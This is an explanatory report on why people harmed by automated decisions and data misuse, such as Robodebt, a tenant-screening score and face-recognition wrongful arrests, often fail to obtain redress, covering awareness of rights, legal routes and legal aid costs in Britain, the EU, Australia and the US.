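# Unequal access to justice for data and algorithmic harms

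## What must a person do to get redress for a data or algorithmic harm?

Public agencies, landlords, lenders, employers and police forces use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a home, a loan or a job, and whom to investigate. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an official or company makes by relying mainly on software output. When such a decision is wrong, or when an organisation misuses someone's personal data, the law in most rich democracies gives the person affected some way to object. Recourse is the set of ways a person can get the decision reviewed and changed. Redress is what the person gets if the objection succeeds, which may be a correction, money, an apology or a change to the system. People who have a right to redress often don't get it, and some are less likely to get it than others.

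Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people whose reported earnings did not match their tax records. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six seemed to have earned money while claiming, and got a debt notice. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

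Mary Louis, a Black woman who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the management company emailed her more than two months later to say that a "third party service" had turned her down. The service, SafeRent, scores rental applicants, and she had needed a score of at least 443. The management company gave no further explanation and offered no appeal, and Louis rented somewhere more expensive.

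In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports her legal complaint, which says that face recognition software matched the picture on a thief's fake identity card to a photograph of her on social media, and that a detective then asked for a warrant. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with unrelated probation matters, and in North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

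### Routes and rights

A challenge is any formal attempt to get a decision or a use of data corrected. The least formal kind is internal review, in which the person asks the organisation to look at its own decision again. For British benefit claimants, this is called mandatory reconsideration, and most must go through it before they can appeal. It is free and needs no lawyer, but the reviewer works for the body that made the mistake. Louis had no access to an internal review.

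A person can take a complaint outside the organisation to a regulator or ombudsman. In Europe, complaints about personal data go to a data protection authority, which can demand documents that the complainant could not get and order the organisation to change what it does. The next step is a tribunal or court. Tribunals are less formal, and people often appear before them without a lawyer. Courts can award compensation, but their procedure is hard to follow without someone who knows the rules. The last option is a group action, one lawsuit for many people with the same complaint, which is what Louis's case became.

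The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, adds rights that concern data in particular:

- Article 15 lets people obtain the data that an organisation holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that software takes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and in most permitted cases lets the person demand human intervention and contest the result.
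- Article 77 lets people complain to a data protection authority.
- Article 79 lets them take the organisation that handled their data to court.
- Article 82 entitles them to compensation for financial and non-financial damage.

Britain kept these rights after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow fully automated decisions in more cases but keep the right to contest them. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so Louis relied on the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, and Lipps sued for false arrest, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution.

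### The steps of a challenge

On any of these routes, a person has to notice the harm, see it as a legal wrong, find out who is responsible, get help, prove the case, wait for a decision, and then get the result enforced.

Lipps could hardly have missed the harm. A person who received a Robodebt letter might well have noticed the debt but missed the error, because a government letter with a figure on it looks like a bill. Louis knew about the score only because the management company's email mentioned it. If the company had never replied, she would not have known she had anything to complain about.

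Recognising a legal wrong is harder than it sounds to lawyers. Genn (2025), in *Let's not talk about Access to Justice*, recalled proposing a free legal advice service to a family doctor, who answered that the patients did not have legal problems. Yet the patients faced things like imminent eviction, losing a job or being unable to get benefits. Genn calls such problems "justiciable", meaning that they raise legal issues whether or not the person recognises them as legal. Burnett and Sandefur (2026), in *Global Perspectives on People-Centered Justice*, count more than 250 studies of legal needs in over 110 countries and jurisdictions, and a consistent finding is that most people likewise do not see the legal side of their own problems.

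A person must also work out whom to blame when several organisations each played a part. SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company was not liable for discrimination because the landlord made the final decision. According to Fortune (2024), Louis's attorneys and the US Department of Justice replied that the score still played a role in access to housing, and the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In the Lipps case, an investigator in West Fargo used the software, while a detective in neighbouring Fargo asked for the warrant. Lipps's complaint names the detective and the city of Fargo, but does not accuse the detective of using the software himself.

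People may get help from a private lawyer, a charity or legal aid, which is publicly or charitably funded advice and representation for people who cannot pay. In Katie Boyle's 2022 briefing for the Nuffield Foundation, practitioners across the UK who support people with housing, food, fuel and social security problems reported that people with advice and representation do better, even in tribunals and before ombudsmen, where a lawyer is not required. They also reported that advisers have become scarcer since the legal aid cuts of 2012.

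Bank records gave Lipps an alibi. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, had one too. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Because they had alibis, neither of them had to explain how the software went wrong. A tenant with a low score has no equivalent proof, and can show that the score is wrong or unfair only with evidence access, which means being able to see the inputs, outputs or logic behind a decision well enough to test it.

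People may wait years for redress, sometimes while the harm continues. Three and a half years passed between Louis's refusal and the judge's final approval of a settlement. Osorio's suit had only survived a motion to dismiss by November 2026, when a federal judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at that stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields American officials from personal liability. The ruling may help others, since CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Lipps's suit is at an earlier stage. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and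 wants the case dismissed, although its former police chief acknowledged "investigative errors" in March.

Even after a successful claim, somebody has to check that the company keeps to the changes it agreed to make. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for people whom landlords had refused (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*). Only voucher holders in Massachusetts qualified. The company also had to stop showing its score in certain cases, including for applicants with vouchers, but it admitted no fault (Insurance Journal, 2024). Boyle's briefing distinguishes remedies that fix one person's problem from remedies that fix it for everyone affected, and adds a further stage, feedback that stops the same error from happening again. By that standard, the change to the scores matters more than the payments.

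### Naming, blaming and claiming

The best-known account of how people get stuck on this path is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which covers disputes in general, not software. It begins with harms that nobody has noticed, called unperceived injurious experiences, such as cancer in people who live downwind of a nuclear test site and do not know they have it. The first step, naming, is recognizing that an experience has injured you. The second, blaming, is attributing the injury to someone's fault and believing that something might be done about it. The third, claiming, is telling the party at fault and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses all or part of the claim, a dispute exists, and a delay that the claimant takes for resistance counts as a refusal.

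Most of the claims that are lost, they argued, are lost early, because people do not perceive the injury, do not blame anyone for it, or complain to friends but never to the person responsible. This made them suspicious of legal aid, small claims courts and fee waivers, which help people who already have a dispute. If class and education determine who gets that far, these reforms add to the advantages of people who were already ahead and do not address inequality in the earlier stages, which are the hardest to see.

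Early losses are also hard to measure, as the three authors knew, because asking shipyard workers about symptoms changes what they perceive. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a later commentary on this research, adds that the three stages blur into one another and that many unperceived injuries cannot be recorded. The claim that most attrition comes early is therefore plausible, but the data behind it are thinner than its fame suggests. People also may not move through the stages in order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviews 572 articles that use or cite the framework and describes a process in which people return to earlier stages. A Robodebt recipient, for example, could easily have paid, forgotten about it, and felt wronged only on hearing the news from court.

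The framework is also awkward to apply to data harms. Unlike an asbestos worker with breathing trouble, an applicant whom a score pushes down a list may feel nothing, so naming the harm depends on what the organisation chooses to disclose.

### Repeat players and the cost of paperwork

Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that once a person gets as far as a claim, the outcome depends heavily on how often each side has used the courts before. One-shotters, such as an accident victim or a person accused of a crime, rarely go to court, and their claims are either very large relative to their means or too small to be worth the cost. Repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. They write the forms and contracts beforehand, have specialists on hand, know the court staff, and can accept some losses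 if they do well on average.

Repeat players can also shape the legal rules by choosing which cases to settle. An insurer or an agency can settle the cases that look likely to set a bad precedent for it and fight the ones it expects to win, so over time the decided cases come to favor it. A person with a single claim has no reason to turn down a good offer to help later claimants. The SafeRent case fits this pattern only partly, because the company settled after the judge had ruled against it on the motion to dismiss, and later tenants can cite that ruling.

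Benefit claimants don't fit neatly as either one-shotters or repeat players. Galanter remarked in a footnote that they deal with the agency repeatedly but can afford at most one attempt at litigation. He thought one-shotters had a single advantage, that they can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal next time. Claimants lack it because they still depend on the agency for next month's payment. Boyle's practitioners described people who would not pursue a case for fear of retribution, and the research suggested that this fear was sometimes justified.

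The right remedy depends on how much of this comes from repetition and how much from money. If the trouble is a lack of money for lawyers, case-by-case legal aid will go a long way. If it is repetition, claimants need a standing organisation that learns from each case and can hold out for a precedent. *A Classic at 25* (1999) includes the objection that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly come out ahead there.

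Galanter wrote about litigation, but other research covers the costs that stop people before they get that far. Its central text is Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018), which is mainly about public services. The book divides the costs of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what exists and what it requires), compliance costs (forms, documents, time) and psychological costs (stress, stigma, loss of autonomy). Challenging a decision involves all three. Robodebt recipients, for example, had to learn how officials had calculated the debt, find old payslips, and live with being treated as cheats.

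Evidence from benefits programmes suggests that hassle can deter the people who need help most, although some economists have defended it as a filter that deters those who need help least. The same defence could be made of hassle in complaints procedures, as a filter for weak complaints. Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, discusses a study in which closing field offices for US disability programmes made the targeting worse, and reports that people in poor physical or mental health have more difficulty overcoming burdens. Herd and Moynihan, in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?*, found that average burdens in American social programmes had fallen over thirty years while inequality in who bears them had grown.

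They point out that burdens result from choices and can be shifted. An agency can search its own databases instead of asking the citizen for a document. Robodebt did the reverse by making recipients check discrepancies that officials had once checked before calling them debts.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

Much law treats vulnerability as a property of groups. The preamble to the GDPR, for example, mentions vulnerable people and singles out children. This is convenient because an agency can make a rule for children or disabled people without looking into each person's circumstances. The bioethicist Florencia Luna objected in 2009 that such labels stick to people, and proposed instead that vulnerability comes in layers that circumstances can add or remove. The legal theorist Martha Fineman had gone further in 2008, arguing that vulnerability is the universal human condition and that we should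 therefore examine how institutions protect some people better than others. But if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer helps an adviser choose whom to see first from a queue of forty people.

The Lipps case supports both camps. Anyone in a jail several states from home would struggle to collect bank records, however capable they were the week before. But Lipps stayed in jail only because she could not pay the bond, and she already had no money before she was jailed. A workable definition therefore combines one camp's list with the other's test: vulnerable people are those whose poverty, disability, age, language, migration status or dependence on the decision-maker makes harm more likely or harder to challenge. On this definition, migration status matters a great deal in a dispute with an immigration office and perhaps not at all in a dispute with a phone company.

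### How small disadvantages multiply

An invented example shows how differences at each step compound. Suppose that software wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people with little money or education. Of these, 70% notice the mistake, 50% of those recognize it as a legal wrong, 40% of those find help, and 50% of those persist to the end, so 70 people (7%) reach a result. For 1,000 better-placed people, suppose the rates are 90%, 80%, 80% and 80%, so 461 (46%) reach a result. The better-placed people are at most twice as likely to get through any one step, but more than six times as likely to reach a result.

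Repairing only one step has a limited effect. If the worse-placed group found help as often as the other, the share of its members who get redress would double to 14%, and repairing any other single step would raise it less. Such estimates are probably too high. For example, people who notice a harm only because a campaign told them about it may well drop out later at higher rates than those who spotted it themselves.

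The same arithmetic bears on Felstiner and his co-authors' suspicion about late reforms. A support scheme might halve the drop-out at the last step for everybody, raising persistence from 50% to 75% in one group and from 80% to 90% in the other. The worse-placed group would gain 35 results per thousand people and the better-placed group 58, although the scheme would do more for each worse-placed person who reached it. The ratio between the groups' results would fall from about 6.6 to 4.9. Whether such a reform reduces inequality therefore depends on whether one measures the absolute gap or the ratio, and 860 of the worse-placed thousand would never get far enough to use it.

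## Do people know that a system wronged them and that they can complain?

The example above used invented rates for noticing a mistake and for recognizing it as a legal wrong. Real rates are hard to find, partly because people can lack two kinds of knowledge. Some do not know that software, or data from another organisation, shaped the decision they received. Others know or suspect this but do not know that they have a legal right or where to complain. A regulator, an advice charity or a well-informed neighbour can tell someone about a right, but usually only the organisation itself can tell them about the software.

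### Decisions that do not mention the software

The best-documented case is Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most state benefits. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of automated government tools, and by September 2025 it had found nine in welfare administration. It rated six "low transparency", meaning the public can learn very little about them, and the other three "medium". The two counts aren't directly comparable, since many of the 58 may only move a form from one queue to another, but outsiders cannot easily check which of them matter to claimants.

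The register listed 41 tools across government when it launched and 55 by October 2023, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The total was still 55 in August 2024, when Shawn Mach, an administrator of a forum for welfare rights advisers, posted the charity's figures. For 83.6% of the tools, freedom of information requests had been the only way to discover them or to understand them more fully.

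One of the DWP's tools gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends local councils a list of claims to review. A tenant who then gets a letter from the council has no reason to suspect that the DWP scored them. Another tool, in use since 2021, scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and officials review the riskiest. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's own analysis, which found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although officials were less likely to find those referrals correct. It also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones. Some wrongly flagged claimants presumably waited longer for money they needed that week, and to them the delay would have looked like ordinary slow processing. Only the department could see the pattern,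 because it had all the referrals, and even it could test fully only for age discrimination.

The government has since disclosed much more. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies use to describe their tools, dates from 2021 but was hardly used until ministers made it compulsory for central departments. By April 2026 there were 125 records, 116 of them new since the start of 2025. The DWP published 12 of the 125. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, departments met their target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March.

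The record for the advances model is also there, but it has redactions in 17 fields, including how the department collects the data and with whom it shares them. The department argues that the missing details could help fraudsters. This is a fair reason not to publish the warning signs that the model looks for, but a much weaker reason not to tell a claimant afterwards that a model played a part. Trendall also quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, who points out that people can complain about the misuse of a Freedom of Information Act exemption, but have no such route when a department uses the same exemption in a transparency record.

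That complaint route does work. The DWP refused to give one requester a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the official register, because it intended to publish the information later. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), which enforces Britain's data protection and freedom of information laws, ordered the DWP to hand over the list.

Even a complete register would show people which tools exist, but not whether one of them affected the decision they received. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, describes a meeting in December 2023 at which lawyers and charities said that clients with apparently unfair decisions struggled to find out what part automation had played. Some of the lawyers thought public authorities used the law enforcement exemption as a blanket reason to refuse disclosure, without considering whether it would do any harm.

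In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, much as an ordinary person might, to see whether they disclosed doing so. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they used automation in decisions, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. Legal authority to automate does not prove that an agency does so, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies, so most of the ten that did not mention automation may have had nothing to disclose. But outside sources pointed to automation in at least two agencies that had not disclosed any.

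This seems at odds with ANU Cybernetics' tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, which finds published statements about AI from 112 of 126 agencies. A case in the OAIC's review suggests how both can be true. One agency said that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the OAIC then found, in the notes to a legal instrument, that software calculated the fees in the agency's online portal. The agency's statement may have been accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI. A similar statement about Robodebt could also have been accurate, because its income averaging was simple arithmetic. The OAIC now wants agencies to disclose every type of automation, including simple calculators. The Department of Education, commenting on the new guidelines, accepted the case for transparency but asked the OAIC to make sure that the extra work for agencies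 was "appropriate and well-targeted".

From 10 December 2026, Australian companies will face a similar duty to state in their privacy policies what types of significant decisions their computer programs make (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). A privacy policy is a poor place for this because many people don't read it. In the European Union, only 37.6% of people said they read privacy statements before sharing personal data in 2025 (Euronews, 2026). A policy also describes decisions in general, so a tenant like Mary Louis would still need the email that mentioned her score. People do seem to want to know. In one survey, 79% of respondents gave priority to being told when an organisation is using AI (IT Brief Australia).

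### Knowing that a right exists

*Access to data protection remedies in EU Member States*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in 2014, before the GDPR, was the broadest study at the time of why people do or do not complain about misuse of their data. It draws on interviews and group discussions with more than 700 people in 16 countries between April and September 2012. Of these, 351 were victims or alleged victims, of whom 221 had sought a remedy and 130 had not. The others were judges, lawyers, staff of data protection authorities and people who support victims.

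Most of the victims in the FRA's study said they lacked information. The well-informed minority typically had a legal background or had been through something similar before. Few victims wanted money, and many more wanted to stop the practice or have somebody acknowledge it, so a leaflet that promises compensation might not persuade them to complain. The FRA could only recruit people who already believed that someone had misused their data, so the study leaves out people who never noticed and probably understates the lack of information in the general population.

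The GDPR has since given Europeans more explicit rights, but knowledge of them is still uneven. In the EU's Eurobarometer (2025) survey on digital policy, 59% of respondents knew that fundamental rights also apply online, down three points in a year, according to the Lisbon Council's *Awareness of Fundamental Rights Applied Online*. The figure was 82% in the Netherlands and 39% in Bulgaria. In the 2026 survey, 51% thought that the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44%, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. This figure measures confidence, which may be high even among people who have never heard of an automated refusal.

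In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Public Attitudes Report* (2025) found that almost seven in ten adults said they had heard of the commission, the country's data protection authority. One in five did not know how data protection law affects them, rising to almost three in ten among people aged 55 and over. Just over four in ten said they knew that organisations using new technologies must follow data protection rules, but only 13% were very aware of it.

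For the *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the polling firm Savanta questioned 8,019 adults online and telephoned another 500 who had little or no familiarity with digital devices. When the online group saw a list of data rights, 76% said they knew at least one, up from 73% in 2024. Awareness of the right to see one's own data rose from 36% to 45%. Some 57% had heard of the ICO, and 26% had a clear understanding of what it does.

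Showing people a list of rights overstates their awareness, because it is easier to recognize a right on a screen than to think of it after a refusal. The survey also reports that 76% had exercised at least one right, the same share as knew of one. It seems unlikely that everyone who knew of a data right had used it in a demanding way, so respondents may have been counting everyday acts like refusing cookies. The ICO repeated the survey in 2026 with more than 7,800 adults, and awareness rose again, according to MLex's *Trust in organizations' use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026).

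The telephone group knew significantly less than the online group, and its awareness did not rise. Nearly half of them were 75 or older, and 68% depended on others for help with the internet, up from 58% a year before. They make up only about 7% of adults, so even if none of them could recognize a single right, the figure for all adults would still be about 71%.

The results for vulnerable people are harder to interpret. Respondents with what the ICO calls a vulnerability were more likely than others to have some exposure to data protection (76% against 68%) and to have suffered a data breach (67% against 50%). Disabled people were also more likely than non-disabled people to have suffered a breach (62% against 54%). Perhaps these groups lose control of their data more often because more organisations hold files on them, or perhaps bad experience has taught them what data protection is. The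 survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither gives good reason to think that vulnerable people know how to complain.

Savanta balanced both the online and telephone samples by age, gender, ethnicity and region, but balanced only the online sample by disability and social class. The telephone results are therefore not a safe basis for conclusions about poor or disabled people, who are among the groups of most interest.

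### When a problem is not recognized as legal

In legal needs surveys, interviewers list everyday problems, such as a debt, an eviction or a stopped benefit, before they bring up the law. They ask respondents which ones they have had and what they did about them. Hazel Genn used this approach in England in the 1990s for *Paths to Justice*. The many surveys that Burnett and Sandefur count are good at measuring how often people do nothing, but much worse at explaining why.

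*HMCTS Reform Evaluation* (Harrison, Lemmon and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Ministry of Justice, reports 120 interviews from 2023 with people in England and Wales who had recently had a legal problem and might be vulnerable. About a quarter had dealt with the problem outside the courts and tribunals, and many of these people did not know that a legal route was an option. One, who was owed money, had never thought of it as "something that could go through the courts".

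Those who did reach a court or tribunal often did not know where to get help either. None of the 120 knew that they could contact the courts' own service centres with a question, and whether they found support depended largely on chance. Even people who happily banked or shopped online avoided the courts' digital forms because they feared making a mistake with serious consequences. They preferred paper forms that they could send by recorded delivery. Online hearings were popular, however, especially with people who were anxious or afraid of the other side.

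The study included no asylum seekers and fewer digitally excluded people than planned, and 85 of its 120 participants were women. The groups with any particular disadvantage were too small to compare, and the researchers judged only about two-thirds of the participants to be really vulnerable. The interviews also covered legal problems in general. People with data problems probably do worse, because they may not get anything on paper, as they would with a summons or an unpaid invoice.

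The Civil Justice Council's *Report on Digital Disadvantage* (2025) similarly argues that digital skills do not give people legal understanding. Participants at a forum held by the council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, said that many people do not realise they have a legal problem until it is too late. Such people will not open a court's website, however well designed it is. The report also repeats a figure from a 2023 parliamentary report that about 2.4 million adults cannot do basic tasks such as connecting to Wi-Fi. The council found no agreed definition of digital disadvantage, and its literature review identified eight official trackers that measure different aspects of it with different data.

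The council therefore recommends teaching people about the justice system before they need it. It cites a tribunal in British Columbia that writes everything, including its decisions, for readers with six to eight years of schooling. The council is less convincing when it worries that talking about disadvantage leads back to demands for more legal aid, and prefers to focus on inclusive design. If people lack legal understanding, a clearer form will mainly help those who already know they need one.

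### Would more information produce more complaints?

Telling people how to complain would probably help when complaining takes little effort. Only 28% of the ICO's telephone group report nuisance calls and messages, compared with 55% of the online group, and those who do not report them mostly say that they do not know how. But almost half of the online group do not report them either, so ignorance is not the only obstacle, even when a complaint takes only a few minutes. After a data breach, one victim in ten thought the recommended steps were more trouble than the problem was worth.

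Challenging a benefit decision demands much more. Some of the people Harrison and colleagues interviewed knew they could appeal but didn't, because of the likely cost or because they were frightened. One feared the other side more than they trusted the system. Leslie reports that many clients who had learned that automation played a part in their case would not go to court, because it is slow and burdensome or because they depended on the authority they would be suing. She also notes that authorities often settle the individual's problem before a case begins and keep running the software as before. Knowing about a system's role may therefore help one person get a correction without changing the system.

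Some of the FRA's well-informed minority knew the procedure only because they had already used it, so complaining may have led to knowledge rather than the other way round. Publicity also tends to reach people who are already easy to reach. In Britain, awareness rose among people online but not among the digitally disengaged, which widened the gap between them. General campaigns about rights could therefore favour better-placed people at the first step, much as Felstiner and his colleagues feared late reforms would.

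None of these studies gave information to one group and withheld it from another, so the size of the effect of informing people is a guess. A notice in the decision letter ought to do more than a campaign, because it reaches the people affected when they have something to complain about. The Public Law Project proposed something similar to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It wanted the DWP to tell people when it had used an automated tool in a decision about them, and to plan how to put matters right when a tool had contributed to an unfair result. The committee's central recommendation was instead an annual report to Parliament, from which MPs may learn a lot but which few claimants will read. This recommendation falls short of what is needed, according to Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*.

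People would also soon learn to skip individual notices if every applicant got one, as they skip cookie banners. The DWP paid about 1.4 million Universal Credit advances in 2024–25, and if each applicant got a paragraph about risk scoring, most would be reading about a score that made no difference to them. It would be better to notify only the applicants the model flagged for review, and to name the office that handles complaints. The notice still would not tell them why they were flagged, because the right to an explanation is separate and harder to use.

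### What surveys of remembered problems miss

Surveys capture only the problems that respondents remember and recognize as problems. Someone who paid a Robodebt in 2017 and felt wronged only after the news from court would, if interviewed that year, have described a debt or not mentioned it. A legal needs survey that asks about the past year or two would have recorded the debt at most, without showing that the person had been wronged.

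Even people who know that something went badly may not remember it well. Many participants in the courts study could not recall in detail how they had dealt with the court, often because they had been so anxious at the time. If stress makes people forget, surveys will lose the most detail about those who found the process hardest, the people the researchers were looking for.

Respondents also describe a problem by its result. A tenant rejected from three flats because of a screening score will say that it is hard to find somewhere to live, and the interviewer will record a housing problem. Asking directly whether software was involved does not help much, because most people could only guess, and after a year of headlines about AI they might well guess yes. Surveys can therefore undercount or overcount these harms, and it is hard to tell which error is larger.

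An organisation's own records can fill part of this gap. The DWP's comparison of referrals with outcomes showed that its model was referring people over 35 too often, which no claimant could have told an interviewer. The department had this analysis for some time before publishing it, and campaigners had to press for its release.

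## What does a challenge cost, and who pays?

Someone who knows that a decision was wrong and where to complain still has to spend money, time or both to challenge it. The official fee is usually one of the smaller costs.

### The bill

Starting a county court claim in England or Wales for a sum between £500 and £1,000 cost £70 in 2025, and the hearing cost another £85. Filing a civil case in an American federal court costs $405. Courts in both countries waive fees for people who can prove that they are poor, but applying for a waiver means filling in another form and providing more bank statements. Fees put people off, especially when the sum at stake is small. From 2013 to 2017, British employment tribunals charged up to £1,200 for a claim that went to a hearing, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, partly because a fee can make it irrational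 to bring a small claim, even for someone who can afford to pay.

Lawyers cost much more. The Public Law Project (2025) told MPs that one immigration firm received £52 an hour for legal aid work, needed about £70 to break even and earned £88 on private cases. Rohini Jana of the Legal Aid Practitioners Group puts the cost of employing a junior lawyer at £70 to £90 an hour in the Discrimination Law Association's *Doing justice to justice* (2026). Many private solicitors charge far more than £88. American lawyers who act for individuals often charge nothing upfront and take about a third of the winnings, so they need cases that are likely to win money.

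A case about software may also need a technical expert to redo a calculation or test a model. Experts set their own fees, but in an English small claim (generally one for up to £10,000), the winner can recover at most £750 of an expert's fee.

In larger English cases the loser usually has to pay the winner's lawyers as well as their own, so a person who sues a bank and loses can owe tens of thousands of pounds. Small claims are mostly exempt, which protects claimants who lose but prevents those who win from recovering the cost of their own lawyers. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but some statutes, including the Fair Housing Act that Mary Louis relied on, let a court order a losing defendant to pay the winner's.

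Lost wages, travel and care rarely appear on any bill. The winner of an English small claim can recover up to £95 a day for lost earnings, but someone who loses recovers nothing. People pay these costs when they are least able to, because a stopped benefit takes away the bus fare to the adviser. Angela Lipps lost her home and car before she could sue anybody.

### Who qualifies for legal aid

Applicants for legal aid in England and Wales must be poor enough, have a strong enough case, and have a type of problem that the scheme covers.

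The means test excludes anyone with a disposable income above £733 a month. Burrows and Domínguez (2026), in *Changes in the provision of civil legal aid in England and Wales*, note that this limit has hardly changed since 2013, so fewer people qualify each year as wages and prices rise. In July 2026, Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported that Parliament's Justice Committee believes frozen limits have left millions of people ineligible for legal aid but unable to afford a lawyer. The committee had evidence that 76% of single parents with one child at primary school would be in this position.

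The test also counts wealth that a person can't use. The Legal Aid Agency, which runs the scheme, refused one woman legal aid because of the value of her home, although she owned it jointly with an abusive former partner who would not have agreed to sell. She had to bring a separate case, with help from the Public Law Project, to establish that the refusal was unlawful.

Under the merits test, the agency weighs the chance of winning and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost. For many cases it asks whether a reasonable person would pay for the case with their own money. A claim for £1,000 will usually fail that test, however important the money is to the claimant. According to Burrows and Domínguez, the 2012 reforms also barred cases with a 45–49% chance of success, apart from those of overwhelming importance, significant public interest or human rights concern. This puts people with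 claims about software at a disadvantage, because a lawyer who has not seen how the system reached its result can hardly put a percentage on the chance of overturning it.

Legal aid does not cover most data claims. Before April 2013 it covered civil problems unless Parliament had excluded them. Under the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012, it covers only the problems on a list, such as evictions, asylum, detention under mental health law and family cases involving domestic violence. The list does not include claims for compensation for misuse of personal data or disputes with a lender over a credit score. It does include discrimination claims and most judicial reviews, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. A person could therefore get legal aid to argue that a ministry's software is unlawful or that a landlord's scoring tool is racist, but not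 to argue that the tool used somebody else's records by mistake. Mix-ups of this kind are probably the most common errors and the easiest to prove.

People with problems outside the list can apply for exceptional case funding. They must usually show that a refusal would breach their human rights, or risk doing so (Legal Aid Agency, *LAA DLAC Annual Report 2024 25*), and they must still pass the ordinary means and merits tests. The agency received 971 applications across all types of case in the first quarter of 2025 (Ministry of Justice, *Legal aid statistics England and Wales bulletin Jan to Mar 2025*, 2025) and 914 in the last quarter (Resolution, *Legal aid statistics October*, 2026). Immigration cases drove the growth in the first quarter and inquests in the last. Few people with a wrong credit score are likely to get through this process, or even start it.

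### What the 2012 Act removed

Newman and Robins (2022) write in *‘The Demise of Legal Aid’* that 29,801 people received legal aid for welfare cases in 2011–12 and only 308 did in 2016–17, figures that often appear in accounts of the legal aid cuts. They come from a parliamentary answer in which the Ministry of Justice counted only disability benefit cases, and counted them when the lawyers finished and claimed payment.

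The figures for all welfare benefits are larger and the fall is steeper. Lawyers opened 102,920 cases in 2011–12 and 82,554 the year after, according to another answer from the Ministry of Justice. In 2013–14, the first year under the Act, they opened 163. The number rose to 505 in 2014–15 but fell to 51 by 2023–24, according to Wilding's *Legal aid*, which uses the same series.

Parliament caused the first fall by taking most benefits work out of the scheme. The second happened while the scope stayed roughly the same, and Wilding finds no reason why the number of eligible people would have dropped by almost 90% in a decade. She concludes that lawyers have stopped taking the work because the scope is so narrow and the fees so low that a firm cannot afford to keep a benefits specialist. Restoring the old scope would not by itself bring the old numbers back, since many of the people who did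 the work have left or lost the skill.

Legal aid now covers benefit appeals only from the Upper Tribunal onwards, which a claimant reaches after losing at the first tribunal. It normally doesn't cover early advice or the first appeal, where the facts are decided. Osbornes Law's *Osbornes Wins Judicial Review on Legal Aid Fees* describes how the firm sued over the legal aid fee, a flat £208 however long a case took. In January 2025 the government settled and agreed to let firms claim their actual costs, at legal aid rates, once these passed three times the flat fee.

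Across all civil law, Burrows and Domínguez find that legal aid cases had fallen by about 57% by 2024, while spending fell by nearly 15% after inflation. Initial advice fell most, and the Ministry of Justice puts it at less than a quarter of its level before the Act. The percentage fall in cases was similar in rich and poor areas, but poor areas lost more cases per head because they had many more to begin with.

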